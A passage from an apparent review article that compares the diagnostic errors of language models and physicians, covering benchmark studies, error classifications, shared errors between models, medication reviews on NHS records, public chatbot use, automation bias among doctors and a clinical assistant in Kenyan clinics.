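Most of the lead over physicians therefore comes from GPT-5 itself. Adding the five roles improved accuracy by about four percentage points, or 13 cases, and affected the cost much more. The scurvy case is an example of how arguing against the leading diagnosis might prevent fixation on it, but a few chosen examples are not enough to estimate how often it does.

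### What the physicians could use

In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 generalists, mostly primary care doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience. The doctors could ask as many questions and order as many tests as they liked. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. On average they got 19.9% of the cases right, and the best doctor got 41%.

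In the published study, physicians without reference materials scored 22%, and those who had them scored 36%. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that these materials included textbooks and internet search. The article also cites a criticism from the technology site TechCrunch that specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. A primary care doctor who suspects an unusual cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist, and the test gave no credit for a good referral. The system's score of 83% is therefore far better than that of a generalist working alone, but it doesn't establish how the system compares with a hospital team.

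On a second set of 325 emergency patients, whose cases were more typical, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The system was about 1.7 times as accurate as physicians on this set, and 2.3 or almost four times as accurate in the other comparisons. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the middle figure, "more than twice as accurate". The physicians' score was 11 points higher on the more typical cases and the system's was slightly lower, so the system's lead narrowed but remained large.

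*SDBench*, a page about the test by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes the test's hospital records as closer in form to discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, when they usually know the diagnosis and have a good idea which facts mattered. The simulated patient is also unusually helpful. In one case from the journal, a man in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. When MAI-DxO asked him about it directly, he admitted it, though a real patient might have denied it. MAI-DxO reached the diagnosis at a cost of $795, while the o3 model had missed it at a cost of $3,431.

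### Rare diseases and missing legs

These scores are compatible with the failures on mARC-QA, since a case can be hard because it is medically rare or because it is logically unusual. Scurvy is rare in rich countries, but the patient's findings all point to it. The woman with calf pain and no calf has a common complaint, but one fact rules out what the others suggest.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one patient in 100,000 has scurvy, and that a particular patient has five findings that are each 20 times as common in people with scurvy as in others. If the findings are independent, together they multiply the odds of scurvy by 20⁵, or 3.2 million, so the odds favor scurvy by 32 to one. A doctor who has never seen scurvy may not think of the five associations needed to reach this diagnosis, but they probably appear many times in a language model's training text.

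If the odds of a clot in a painful calf start at one to ten, and the flight, the hormones and the one-sided pain each multiply them by five, the odds become 12.5 to one in favour of a clot. The amputation, which a doctor in the room would see at once, multiplies them by zero. A model that treated the amputation as one more clue, and divided the odds by ten, would still favour the clot by 1.25 to one. More clues of the familiar kind help with scurvy but make this mistake more likely.

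This account fits the finding that the mARC-QA questions physicians found hardest were no harder than the rest for DeepSeek-R1. But it is still a hypothesis about how the models work, and real cases often mix the two difficulties. The journal's cases also contain misleading clues, and GPT-5's search for a nerve disorder in the patient with scurvy looks like fixation. High scores on such cases show that models can often reach the right diagnosis despite ordinary distractions. To test the two difficulties separately, researchers could write typical cases of both rare and common diseases, add a fact to each that rules out the expected diagnosis, and give both versions of each case to doctors and models.

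Neither kind of case tests how a system handles a patient with nothing seriously wrong. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that the journal's cases include no healthy people or harmless conditions, so they could not measure false alarms. Suppose a system recognises 83% of patients with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and wrongly diagnoses it in 1% of people without it. The system would still score 83% on the journal's cases, but among 10,000 people it would raise about 100 false alarms for at most one correct diagnosis.

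### Severity and warning

By the time of hospital admission, o1 had missed the diagnosis in 14 of the 76 emergency patients, and the second physician had missed it in 23. These totals would mean something very different if the missed diagnoses were clots in the lungs rather than chest infections. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the study doesn't analyse where the model fails or for whom. The errors could be concentrated in older patients, for instance, or in people with unusual symptoms.

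One of the written experiments did account for severity, using 18 teaching cases for which earlier researchers had listed the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, those too dangerous to overlook. At first presentation, o1-preview included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, but in about a quarter of the cases it left out more than a third. It did not do significantly better than attending physicians or doctors in training. Eighteen cases are too few to rule out an advantage, but the model's large leads elsewhere in the study are not evidence of one here.

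The scores also don't show whether a wrong answer came with a warning. Suppose the second physician had marked 18 of the 23 misses as doubtful and asked for another test, while o1 expressed no doubt about any of its 14. The physician would have made five unflagged errors and the model 14, despite the model's higher accuracy. Graders could not have seen this difference, because the answers had been reduced to lists of disease names to hide their source, which also removed any words of doubt. The MAI-DxO test has a similar gap, since every case ends with one committed diagnosis. Its five-point scale separates a partly right diagnosis from one likely to lead to harmful care, but the headline accuracy counts both as wrong.

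In their preprint, Brodeur and colleagues report asking o1-preview for probabilities in five primary care cases. In a case about a possible urinary infection, the medical literature put the chance of infection after a positive test at 8.3% or less. The model's median estimate over 100 runs was 90%, and the median among 553 practitioners was 80%. The middle half of the model's answers ran from 77% to 95%, a much narrower range than the practitioners' 30% to 95%. The model did much better on a heart case, where its median after a positive test was 10.9%, within the reference range of 2% to 11%, while the practitioners' median was 70%. For a doctor seeking a second opinion, o1-preview would have corrected a common overestimate in the heart case but confidently repeated one in the infection case.

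## Classifications of model errors beside those of clinicians

Among the Boston emergency patients, o1 missed fewer diagnoses than either physician, but these totals do not show whether doctors and models fail for the same reasons. If a doctor misses a clot because she is tired and a model misses one because it overlooks a detail, each could catch many of the other's mistakes, but they are a poor check on each other if both settle on the first plausible answer.

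Researchers have classified the errors of doctors and of models by cause, but seldom in the same study. Comparisons between studies depend heavily on who classified the errors and how they defined the categories.

### How doctors reach a wrong diagnosis

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber and colleagues, 2005) examined 100 errors by specialists in that field. The cases came from autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports, so most were serious. Ninety involved an injury, and 33 patients died.

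Seven of the errors were nobody's fault. The team identified 548 contributing factors in the other 93, or about six per case. Faults in the system, such as inefficient procedures and poor communication, contributed to 65% of the errors, and faults in the doctors' perception or thinking contributed to 74%. These figures imply that about 46 errors involved both. The most common cause was premature closure, in which a doctor stops considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first diagnosis. Lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause.

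*Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* covers 181 errors in outpatient care found in malpractice claims. Doctors failed to order an appropriate test in 55% of them, and took an inadequate history or did an inadequate physical examination in 42%. The reviewers blamed poor judgement in 79% of the errors, lapses of vigilance or memory in 59%, lack of knowledge in 48% and handoffs between staff in 20%.

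Knowledge may look more important here because the reviewers could name several factors for each error, and typically named three. They also knew how each lawsuit had ended, and they agreed only moderately about what counted as an error. The source of the cases also matters, because none of these collections is a random sample of wrong diagnoses. A claim requires a patient to complain. Schiff, Hasan and colleagues (2009) gathered the 583 errors in *Diagnostic error in medicine* by asking clinicians to describe cases they knew of, so a clinician had to have noticed each mistake.

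A doctor's tiredness is harder to find in a patient's record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a survey of 6,695 physicians in which burnout and fatigue were each associated with self-reported major errors. The survey can't establish which came first, since a serious mistake could also leave a doctor burnt out.

### Gastroenterologists and models on the same cases

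In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) classified the errors of both groups. They took 67 difficult cases with digestive symptoms from printed Chinese casebooks, leaving out any they could find online. Twenty-two gastroenterologists, with a median of 18.5 years' experience, each answered at least 40% of the cases. Seven models answered every case four times.

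An answer counted as wrong if none of its diagnoses was correct or close enough to guide a doctor. By that standard, 928 of the models' 1,876 answers were wrong. Two physicians sorted these by cause, and five of the gastroenterologists sorted 224 of their own errors after seeing the correct diagnoses. The main causes were:

| | Wrong answers | Lack of knowledge | Ignored a key clue | Misread a key clue |
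|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 0% | 39.1% | 54.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 90 | 0% | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 4.2% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Five gastroenterologists | 224 | 64.3% | 10.7% | 15.6% |

Missing knowledge accounted for 19.3% of errors by GPT-3.5 and 32.3% of errors by Gemini 1.0 Pro, two weaker models. Their most common error was also failing to use a clue.

The classifications suggest that the doctors failed because they did not know the disease and the stronger models failed because they did not use information in the case, but different people classified the two sets of errors, using different evidence. The pattern would fit the metformin test, in which models endorsed a danger when asked about it and then did not account for it. But a doctor can remember whether he had ever heard of a disease, while the physicians who classified the models' errors had only the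 written answers. If a model did not use a rash as a clue because it had not learned that the rash pointed to a particular disease, a reader would probably conclude that it had overlooked the clue. A doctor classifying his own errors may also find it easier to admit that a disease was new to him than that he overlooked the rash. A fairer comparison would have the same people classify both sets of errors, and would question doctors and models separately about each disease they had missed.

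The share of doctors' errors explained by lack of knowledge, 64.3%, also depends on the choice of cases. It was 49.4% for digestive diseases and 72.4% for diseases from other specialties, such as blood and immune disorders. Graber and colleagues, who studied errors from ordinary practice, found that lack of knowledge was an uncommon cause. Doctors will naturally have more gaps in their knowledge of obscure diseases outside their own field.

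The models' percentages are based on fewer distinct cases than appears in the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 64 errors over four rounds, 15 in each of three rounds and 19 in the other, but many of these must be repeated errors on the same cases.

Yang and colleagues also had physicians compare the models' answers with the patients' records. The physicians found invented details, such as symptoms or examinations not in the record, in 685 of the 1,876 answers. The share ranged from 21.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Within each model, however, answers with invented details were hardly more likely to be wrong than answers without them. A model could invent a symptom in support of the right diagnosis, so preventing inventions would probably not correct most of the wrong diagnoses.

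Nobody checked the gastroenterologists' answers for invented details. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* describes such a check on ward-round notes for patients with acute poisoning. Physicians' notes contained an average of 0.28 invented details, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.1 and 0.26 for a DeepSeek model, and the difference was not significant. The models made more than twice as many omissions, with 1.45 and 1.62 per note compared with the physicians' 0.68. Writing a note differs from making a diagnosis, but the result is a reason not to treat invented details as a fault of models alone.

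### What "premature closure" means in a model

Other researchers have classified only models' errors, often with labels from research on doctors. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) gave six models simulated oral examinations like those medical students take. The model questions and examines a patient, gives a provisional diagnosis, orders tests and then gives a final diagnosis.

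The team read some of the failures and described the common patterns, then had a language model sort a larger number. The model counted 348 cases of inappropriate hypotheses, 291 of premature closure, 90 of inadequate investigation and 9 of wrong disease codes. The paper gives the total number of cases sorted only as "X", apparently a placeholder. Although no doctors took the examination, Chiu and colleagues conclude that most failures reflect reasoning errors common in clinical practice, and that lack of knowledge, such as not knowing which test to order, matters less.

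One of their own examples of inadequate investigation does not look like a lack of knowledge, because the model names the right scan but doesn't order it. A 63-year-old man has a drooping face, numbness and very high blood pressure. The model suggests a stroke in the brainstem and writes that an MRI scan would be ideal for finding it, but orders only a CT scan, which misses most strokes in that region. When the CT shows no new damage, the model could still order the MRI. Instead, it diagnoses a brief interruption of blood flow that leaves no lasting injury. The diagnosis in the answer key is stroke.

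The example of premature closure is debatable for another reason. A 28-year-old man has severe pain in the upper abdomen, and blood tests point clearly to an inflamed pancreas. The model diagnoses pancreatitis with 100% confidence. That diagnosis is correct but omits the cause, which was scarring from an ulcer that had blocked the duct from the pancreas. A doctor who wrote "pancreatitis" on the first evening and looked for the cause the next day would be following normal practice. In this test, giving a final diagnosis ends the case, so the model could not look for the cause later.

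Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, use "premature closure" more broadly, for any case where a model answers although it would have been safer to ask, abstain, refuse or pass the case on. When they removed the correct option from 500 MedQA questions, five models still picked one of the remaining answers 55% to 81% of the time. Graber and colleagues meant a failure to go on considering alternatives. These rates don't measure that, because a model could pick a remaining answer after weighing every option carefully.

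The same difficulty applies to anchoring, the tendency to cling to a first impression. Amoei and colleagues cite separate evidence of it in physicians and in language models. They warn that a shared label does not prove that physicians and models fail on the same cases, and suggest that anchoring in a model may come from the content and order of its prompt. *CLIMB* (2026), a test using cases of patients with several diseases at once, includes a similar caution that concepts from research on clinicians' errors do not identify the mechanism of a model's failure. The likeness to novice doctors that Braitsch and colleagues reported also depends on labels borrowed from research on clinicians' errors.

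Categories drawn from the models' own answers avoid some of this borrowing. In *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, two raters read every wrong diagnosis and derived five kinds of error. One is favouring common diseases even when the model has recognised a clue to a rare one. Another is neglecting negative evidence, meaning findings that count against a diagnosis. Diagnosing a clot in the woman with pain in an amputated leg would be an error of this second kind.

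Even so, results from different schemes are hard to combine. In *ChatGPT in the diagnosis and management of complex polyneuropathies*, GPT-4o made 69 errors on nerve diseases. It misstated or misapplied facts in 27.5% of them and made facts up entirely in 7.2%. Yang and colleagues attributed only 4.2% of the same model's errors to lack of knowledge. Both sets of figures could be right, because a misapplied fact could count as a gap in knowledge under one scheme and a misread clue under the other.

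### Different models, the same wrong answer

A doctor who doubts one model's answer can easily ask another. How much this helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes.

Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik (2026), in *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 on 100 questions in both English and Turkish. Only 23 of the 1,000 answers were wrong. Five questions were answered incorrectly more than once, and for each of these questions the wrong option was the same every time.

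Two questions received five wrong answers each. The first was which human chromosome is smallest. The correct answer is 21, but all five wrong answers were 22, which looks like the obvious choice because chromosomes are numbered roughly from largest to smallest. The second was how likely a woman is to carry the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Her mother was a carrier, so the chance starts at 1/2. She has three healthy sons, which would happen with probability (1/2)³ = 1/8 if she were a carrier and is close to certain if she were not. Her chance is therefore (1/2 × 1/8) ÷ (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2) = 1/9. The five wrong answers to this question were also identical to one another.

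The evidence that models share errors is weaker than "five out of five" suggests. Each model answered every question twice, once per language, and the published counts imply that 10 of the 23 errors came from a model repeating its own mistake in the other language. On each of the three questions with only two wrong answers, both could have come from the same model. The two questions with five wrong answers must each involve at least three models, so only these two give clear evidence of agreement between models. Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues present the finding as exploratory.

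Larger tests have had similar results. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 radiology questions to 34 models that a hospital could run on its own computers. A radiologist had marked the wrong options that could lead to meaningful harm. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose such an option. When the team combined the answers of three models by vote, all three chose the same wrong option on about 6% of questions, and voting did no better than the best of the three alone.

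Outside medicine, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but voting was not a reliable way to find it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and models from the same developer. Using the two best models for a second opinion may therefore be less useful than their scores suggest.

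Suppose two models each misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients and give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would misdiagnose only 10 patients (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1). The second model would disagree with 90 of the first model's 100 errors, which would alert the doctor. The models would agree on 820 patients, 810 of them correctly, so a diagnosis they agreed on would be wrong about one time in 82.

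If 60 of the errors are shared, including the one about the woman with no left calf, comparing the two models reveals only 40 of the first model's errors. The models give the same diagnosis for 920 patients and are correct for 860 of them, so a shared diagnosis is wrong about one time in 15. That is only slightly better than the one in 10 for a single model, but the agreement would probably make the doctor much more confident.

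### Do doctors and models miss the same patients?

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared which of 2,133 cases physicians and five models had missed, but did not label the errors. The physicians, users of an online diagnosis platform, had submitted 40,762 lists of diagnoses. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

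An individual physician failed to list the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the models failed to list it in 34% to 54%. A physician listed the correct diagnosis in 30% to 38% of the cases a model missed, and a model listed it in 31% to 51% of the cases a physician missed. Adding one physician to all five models combined still improved the results.

The models' and physicians' errors still overlapped more than chance would predict. Judging from the figures, the model that missed the fewest cases and the physician both failed in about 24% of cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would have failed in 17% (0.34 × 0.49). Some cases are harder for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same software. Over a million tests each, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures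 were independent. A 1985 theoretical paper had predicted such joint failures wherever some inputs are harder than others.

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a starker example from primary care. Five AI systems all gave a wrong first diagnosis in eight of 150 cases, and in seven of those eight, every physician who answered was also wrong. Physicians were right on about 57% of the cases overall, so chance would explain at most three or four of the seven. The cases may have been very hard, or some of the reference diagnoses may have been wrong, which would also make everyone appear wrong.

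On mARC-QA, by contrast, DeepSeek-R1 did no worse on the questions that most physicians missed than on the rest. Whether doctors and models get the same cases wrong seems to depend on what makes a case difficult. Vague symptoms give both too little evidence, but one may overlook a missing limb that is obvious to the other.

Zöller and colleagues also found that combining the models' lists generally did at least as well as the best single model, unlike the votes on radiology and law. A combined list of five diagnoses can keep a correct answer that only one model proposed, which a vote for a single answer would discard. Asking a second model may therefore be more useful for adding possible diagnoses than for confirming one.

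### Likenesses and differences

In this table, "direct" means researchers measured doctors and models in the same study. "Inference" means the comparison combines results from separate studies or is based on reasoning about how people and models work.

| Kind of error | Doctors and models | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Alike | Most common single cause in Graber and colleagues' cases; 291 model errors in Chiu and colleagues' test | Inference |
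| Anchoring | Alike | Separate studies of physicians and models | Inference |
| Missing the same cases | Partly alike | More overlap than chance, but many rescues in both directions (Zöller and colleagues) | Direct |
| Invented details in ward notes | Alike | 0.28 per note for physicians, 0.24 and 0.26 for models | Direct |
| Omissions in ward notes | Different | 0.68 per note for physicians, 1.45 and 1.62 for models | Direct |
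| Lack of knowledge in hard cases | Different | 64.3% of physicians' errors, 0% to 4.2% for the strongest models (Yang and colleagues) | Direct, but different people sorted the errors |
| Errors linked to fatigue | Different | Survey of 6,695 physicians; models do not tire | Inference |
| Breaches of physical sense | Different | Models' explanations on mARC-QA; no record of the physicians' reasons | Inference |
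| Invented equipment | Different | The forehead blood pressure cuff | Inference |
| No visible hesitation | Different | Models' fluent wrong answers; no matching measurement of doctors | Inference |
| The same error across many patients | Different | Many hospitals can use one model | Inference |

The differences between model and clinician errors that seem most obvious have the weakest support. The five physicians who took mARC-QA only picked options, and nobody asked them why. One of them may have picked the option of measuring blood pressure with a cuff on the forehead, though it is hard to imagine a doctor recommending this. Doctors' typed diagnoses, like models' answers, don't show hesitation, although a colleague can hear a doctor pause before naming a diagnosis aloud. In Wind and colleagues' test, models repeated their harmful wrong answers almost as consistently as their right ones,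 with average consistency scores of 87.8% and 94.9%, but no radiologists answered the questions repeatedly for comparison.

A model's error could recur across many patients because hospitals would have many doctors use the same model. Suppose 1,000 doctors each see one patient like the woman with the amputated leg, and each has a 5% chance of diagnosing a clot. About 50 patients would get an unnecessary scan. If the doctors all relied on one model instead, all 1,000 patients would get the scan if the model always diagnosed a clot, and none would if it never did. Doctors can share a bad habit too, but they rarely all do. For example, practitioners overestimated the chance of a urinary infection across several hundred responses.

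A consistent error is easier to find, since one test case can expose it before any patient is affected, and a single correction could remove it everywhere. That advantage shrinks when a model's answers vary. Even with the temperature set to zero, Yang and colleagues found that the models' answers agreed only moderately across the four rounds. A hospital could test a case once, get the right diagnosis, and still get the wrong one the next day.

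## Use on real patient records and by real users

Researchers wrote or altered most of the cases that models have failed so far. Real records contain gaps, outdated entries and odd abbreviations that nobody added to test a model, and these could cause more errors. But a doctor or patient usually reads a model's answer before anyone acts on it, and could catch some of the errors.

### Medication reviews on NHS records

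Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested the model gpt-oss-120b on the records of patients in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The model read each patient's coded history, then either listed problems with the patient's medicines and proposed a remedy, or reported that nothing needed to change. An experienced clinician marked every answer.

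The team drew 300 patients from a regional database of 2,125,549 adults and excluded 23, mostly for faulty data, leaving 277. Of the 300, a hundred met at least one standard indicator of unsafe prescribing. Another hundred met none but were similar in age, sex and number of medicines. The last hundred also met none, and the team selected them so that half were patients the model had flagged. The sample therefore has a higher share of complicated patients than an ordinary practice, and the model did worse on those patients.

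The clinician found a problem in 206 patients and none in the other 71. The model flagged all 206, but it also flagged 12 of the 71. It correctly identified every problem in only 121 of the 206 patients, and its remedy was fully right for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly left unflagged, the model was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Among patients who needed a change, it was fully correct for only 34%.

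The perfect detection rate is probably inflated, because the clinician could see the model's answer while judging each patient. Normand and colleagues ran the model again to estimate this effect, and calculated that a fresh run would agree with the clinician about 87.8% of the time on whether a patient had a problem. The run the clinician had read agreed 95.7% of the time. The two figures should be about the same if the clinician had judged independently, so reading the answers seems to have influenced the clinician, even though the clinician's whole task was to find errors in them.

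The team counted 178 failures in 148 patients:

| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 51 | Withholding methotrexate without consulting the specialist who manages it |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines in a frail 80-year-old near the end of life |
| Misunderstanding of how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril, which together made up one dose, as a duplicate |
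| Factual error | 25 | Identifying a nitrate, Monomil XL, as an opioid |
| Unsafe route to the right goal | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Factual errors made up 14% of the failures. The paper classes the other 86% as failures of contextual reasoning.

### The diabetic patient with no recorded insulin

One patient was a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, in which the body makes little or no insulin. Her record showed long-term high blood sugar and a sensor to monitor it, but no insulin prescription. The model recommended starting insulin urgently to prevent ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.

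The clinician pointed out that she must already be taking insulin. A hospital service supplied the insulin, probably through a pump, so it did not appear in her general practice's prescribing record.

As with the amputated leg, a fact in the record rules out the obvious reading, since someone with type 1 diabetes would not survive long without insulin. But here the model also had to recognise that the record was incomplete. Some alarm was reasonable, because a real interruption in her insulin would be an emergency, and a phone call could establish whether there had been one. Starting a second supply without asking could have lowered her blood sugar dangerously.

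### How many of the failures were failures of reasoning?

The ratio of six contextual failures to each factual one depends on how the team classified them. The paper itself attributes the 30 misunderstandings of practice to a gap in the model's knowledge of British prescribing. In one of them, the model advised replacing two perindopril tablets with a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist. In nine of the 51 cases of "overconfidence", the model missed a safety problem, such as a methotrexate patient's need for folic acid. If all 39 counted as factual, the share of factual failures would rise from 14% to 36%, and contextual failures would still be the majority.

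The ramipril case supports the team's interpretation because the model called the second prescription a mistake even though its instructions stated that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose.

The instructions may also have caused some of the overconfidence. They required specific actions, and a referral to a specialist did not count as an intervention unless the model stated what needed to happen. Their example of a good answer began "Stop verapamil immediately", for a patient who was also taking a beta-blocker. In the only failure that the clinician graded as potentially severe, the model advised stopping verapamil immediately in a 76-year-old woman with heart failure, without finding out why she was taking it. The model may have been following the example. It also had no way to ask for more information, yet 42 of the 51 overconfidence failures were cases of acting without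 asking. Normand and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

The clinician expected that following the faulty advice unchecked would have caused no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%, plus the one potentially severe case. These percentages fit a total of 147 patients better than a total of 178 failures. If 147 is the right total, about 12 of the 277 patients (4%) would have faced moderate or severe harm.

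The model's answers also varied more than its firm wording suggested. Over ten runs, only 27 of 190 patients received highly consistent assessments, so many of these errors did not recur every time.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients who consult a model directly have no clinician to check its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose a course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to choose it.

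The team randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, but was significantly more likely to name a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds.

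The transcripts show two separate losses between the model's knowledge and the person's answer:

| Relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from people leaving out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. One gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received advice to lie down in a dark room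 and the other received the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The second loss was larger. People often left the right condition out of their answer even after the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

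The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates the loss. One relevant condition was enough and wrong ones were not penalised, so the scoring again favoured long lists. The gap in choosing a course of action, at least 12 points on average, does not have this problem, and it matters more to a patient deciding whether to go to hospital. The participants were healthy people reading about symptoms. Someone with a real, sudden headache might describe it better, or be too frightened to describe it well.

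Bean and colleagues collected the conversations between August and October 2024, so the models are old, and a current model might ask for the missing symptoms. Higher scores on complete cases are weak evidence that it would, since the older models also scored well on complete cases. At least one problem, inconsistent advice, persisted in a newer model. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a later test of advice on seeking care, in which researchers entered each case repeatedly and GPT-5 gave a mixture of right and wrong recommendations for 42% of the cases.

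Testing a newer model would again require real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Plans for using these models often rely on a doctor to catch their errors, since a doctor should be harder to mislead than a member of the public. But the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of what a model writes. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

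*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this tendency from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases, but only for half of the doctors. About 70% of participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

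Doctors given the error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points. These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw error-free recommendations. If the groups scored equally on those three, the difference on the cases with flawed recommendations was about 28 points for diagnostic reasoning.

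All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They still did worse with flawed advice from the model than with sound advice. The trial cannot show whether the training reduced this loss, because no untrained doctors took part. It also had no group without access to the model, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

The best figures on how experience affects clinicians' responses to wrong AI suggestions come from a mammogram experiment, which used simulated suggestions and no language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how 27 radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which gave them reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists (from 82.3% to 45.5%) than among inexperienced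 ones (from 79.7% to 19.8%). Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often.

### When the sources seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested whether showing doctors the evidence behind a model's answer makes the answer easier to check. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

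With the tool, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model gave a different one. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the model's answer, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions (92%). When at least one source seemed to support the model's answer, they did so in 8 of 23 (34.8%).

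This was not a randomised comparison, and the physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive. A physician already persuaded by the model's answer may have read the source more generously, and the questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Still, the result shows that a doctor can check the source and become more convinced of the error. Explanations have a similar weakness. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate that loss.

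However, doctors do not always copy what they read. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of a chatbot used before real consultations. The researchers trained software to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not, and it did little better than chance. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the test would not reveal a few wrong diagnoses adopted from the chatbot, because rare changes would hardly affect the notes' overall pattern.

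### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

The fullest evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for less time than doctors but diagnose and prescribe independently. The officers have used AI Consult, an assistant based on an OpenAI model, since 2024.

In Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinical officer had asked GPT-4o for advice. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared fully or partly in the final notes. But in 118 visits, the advice helped remove a risk from the clinician's original notes.

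Some of the errors involved local context, as in the NHS records. The model flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. It also expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

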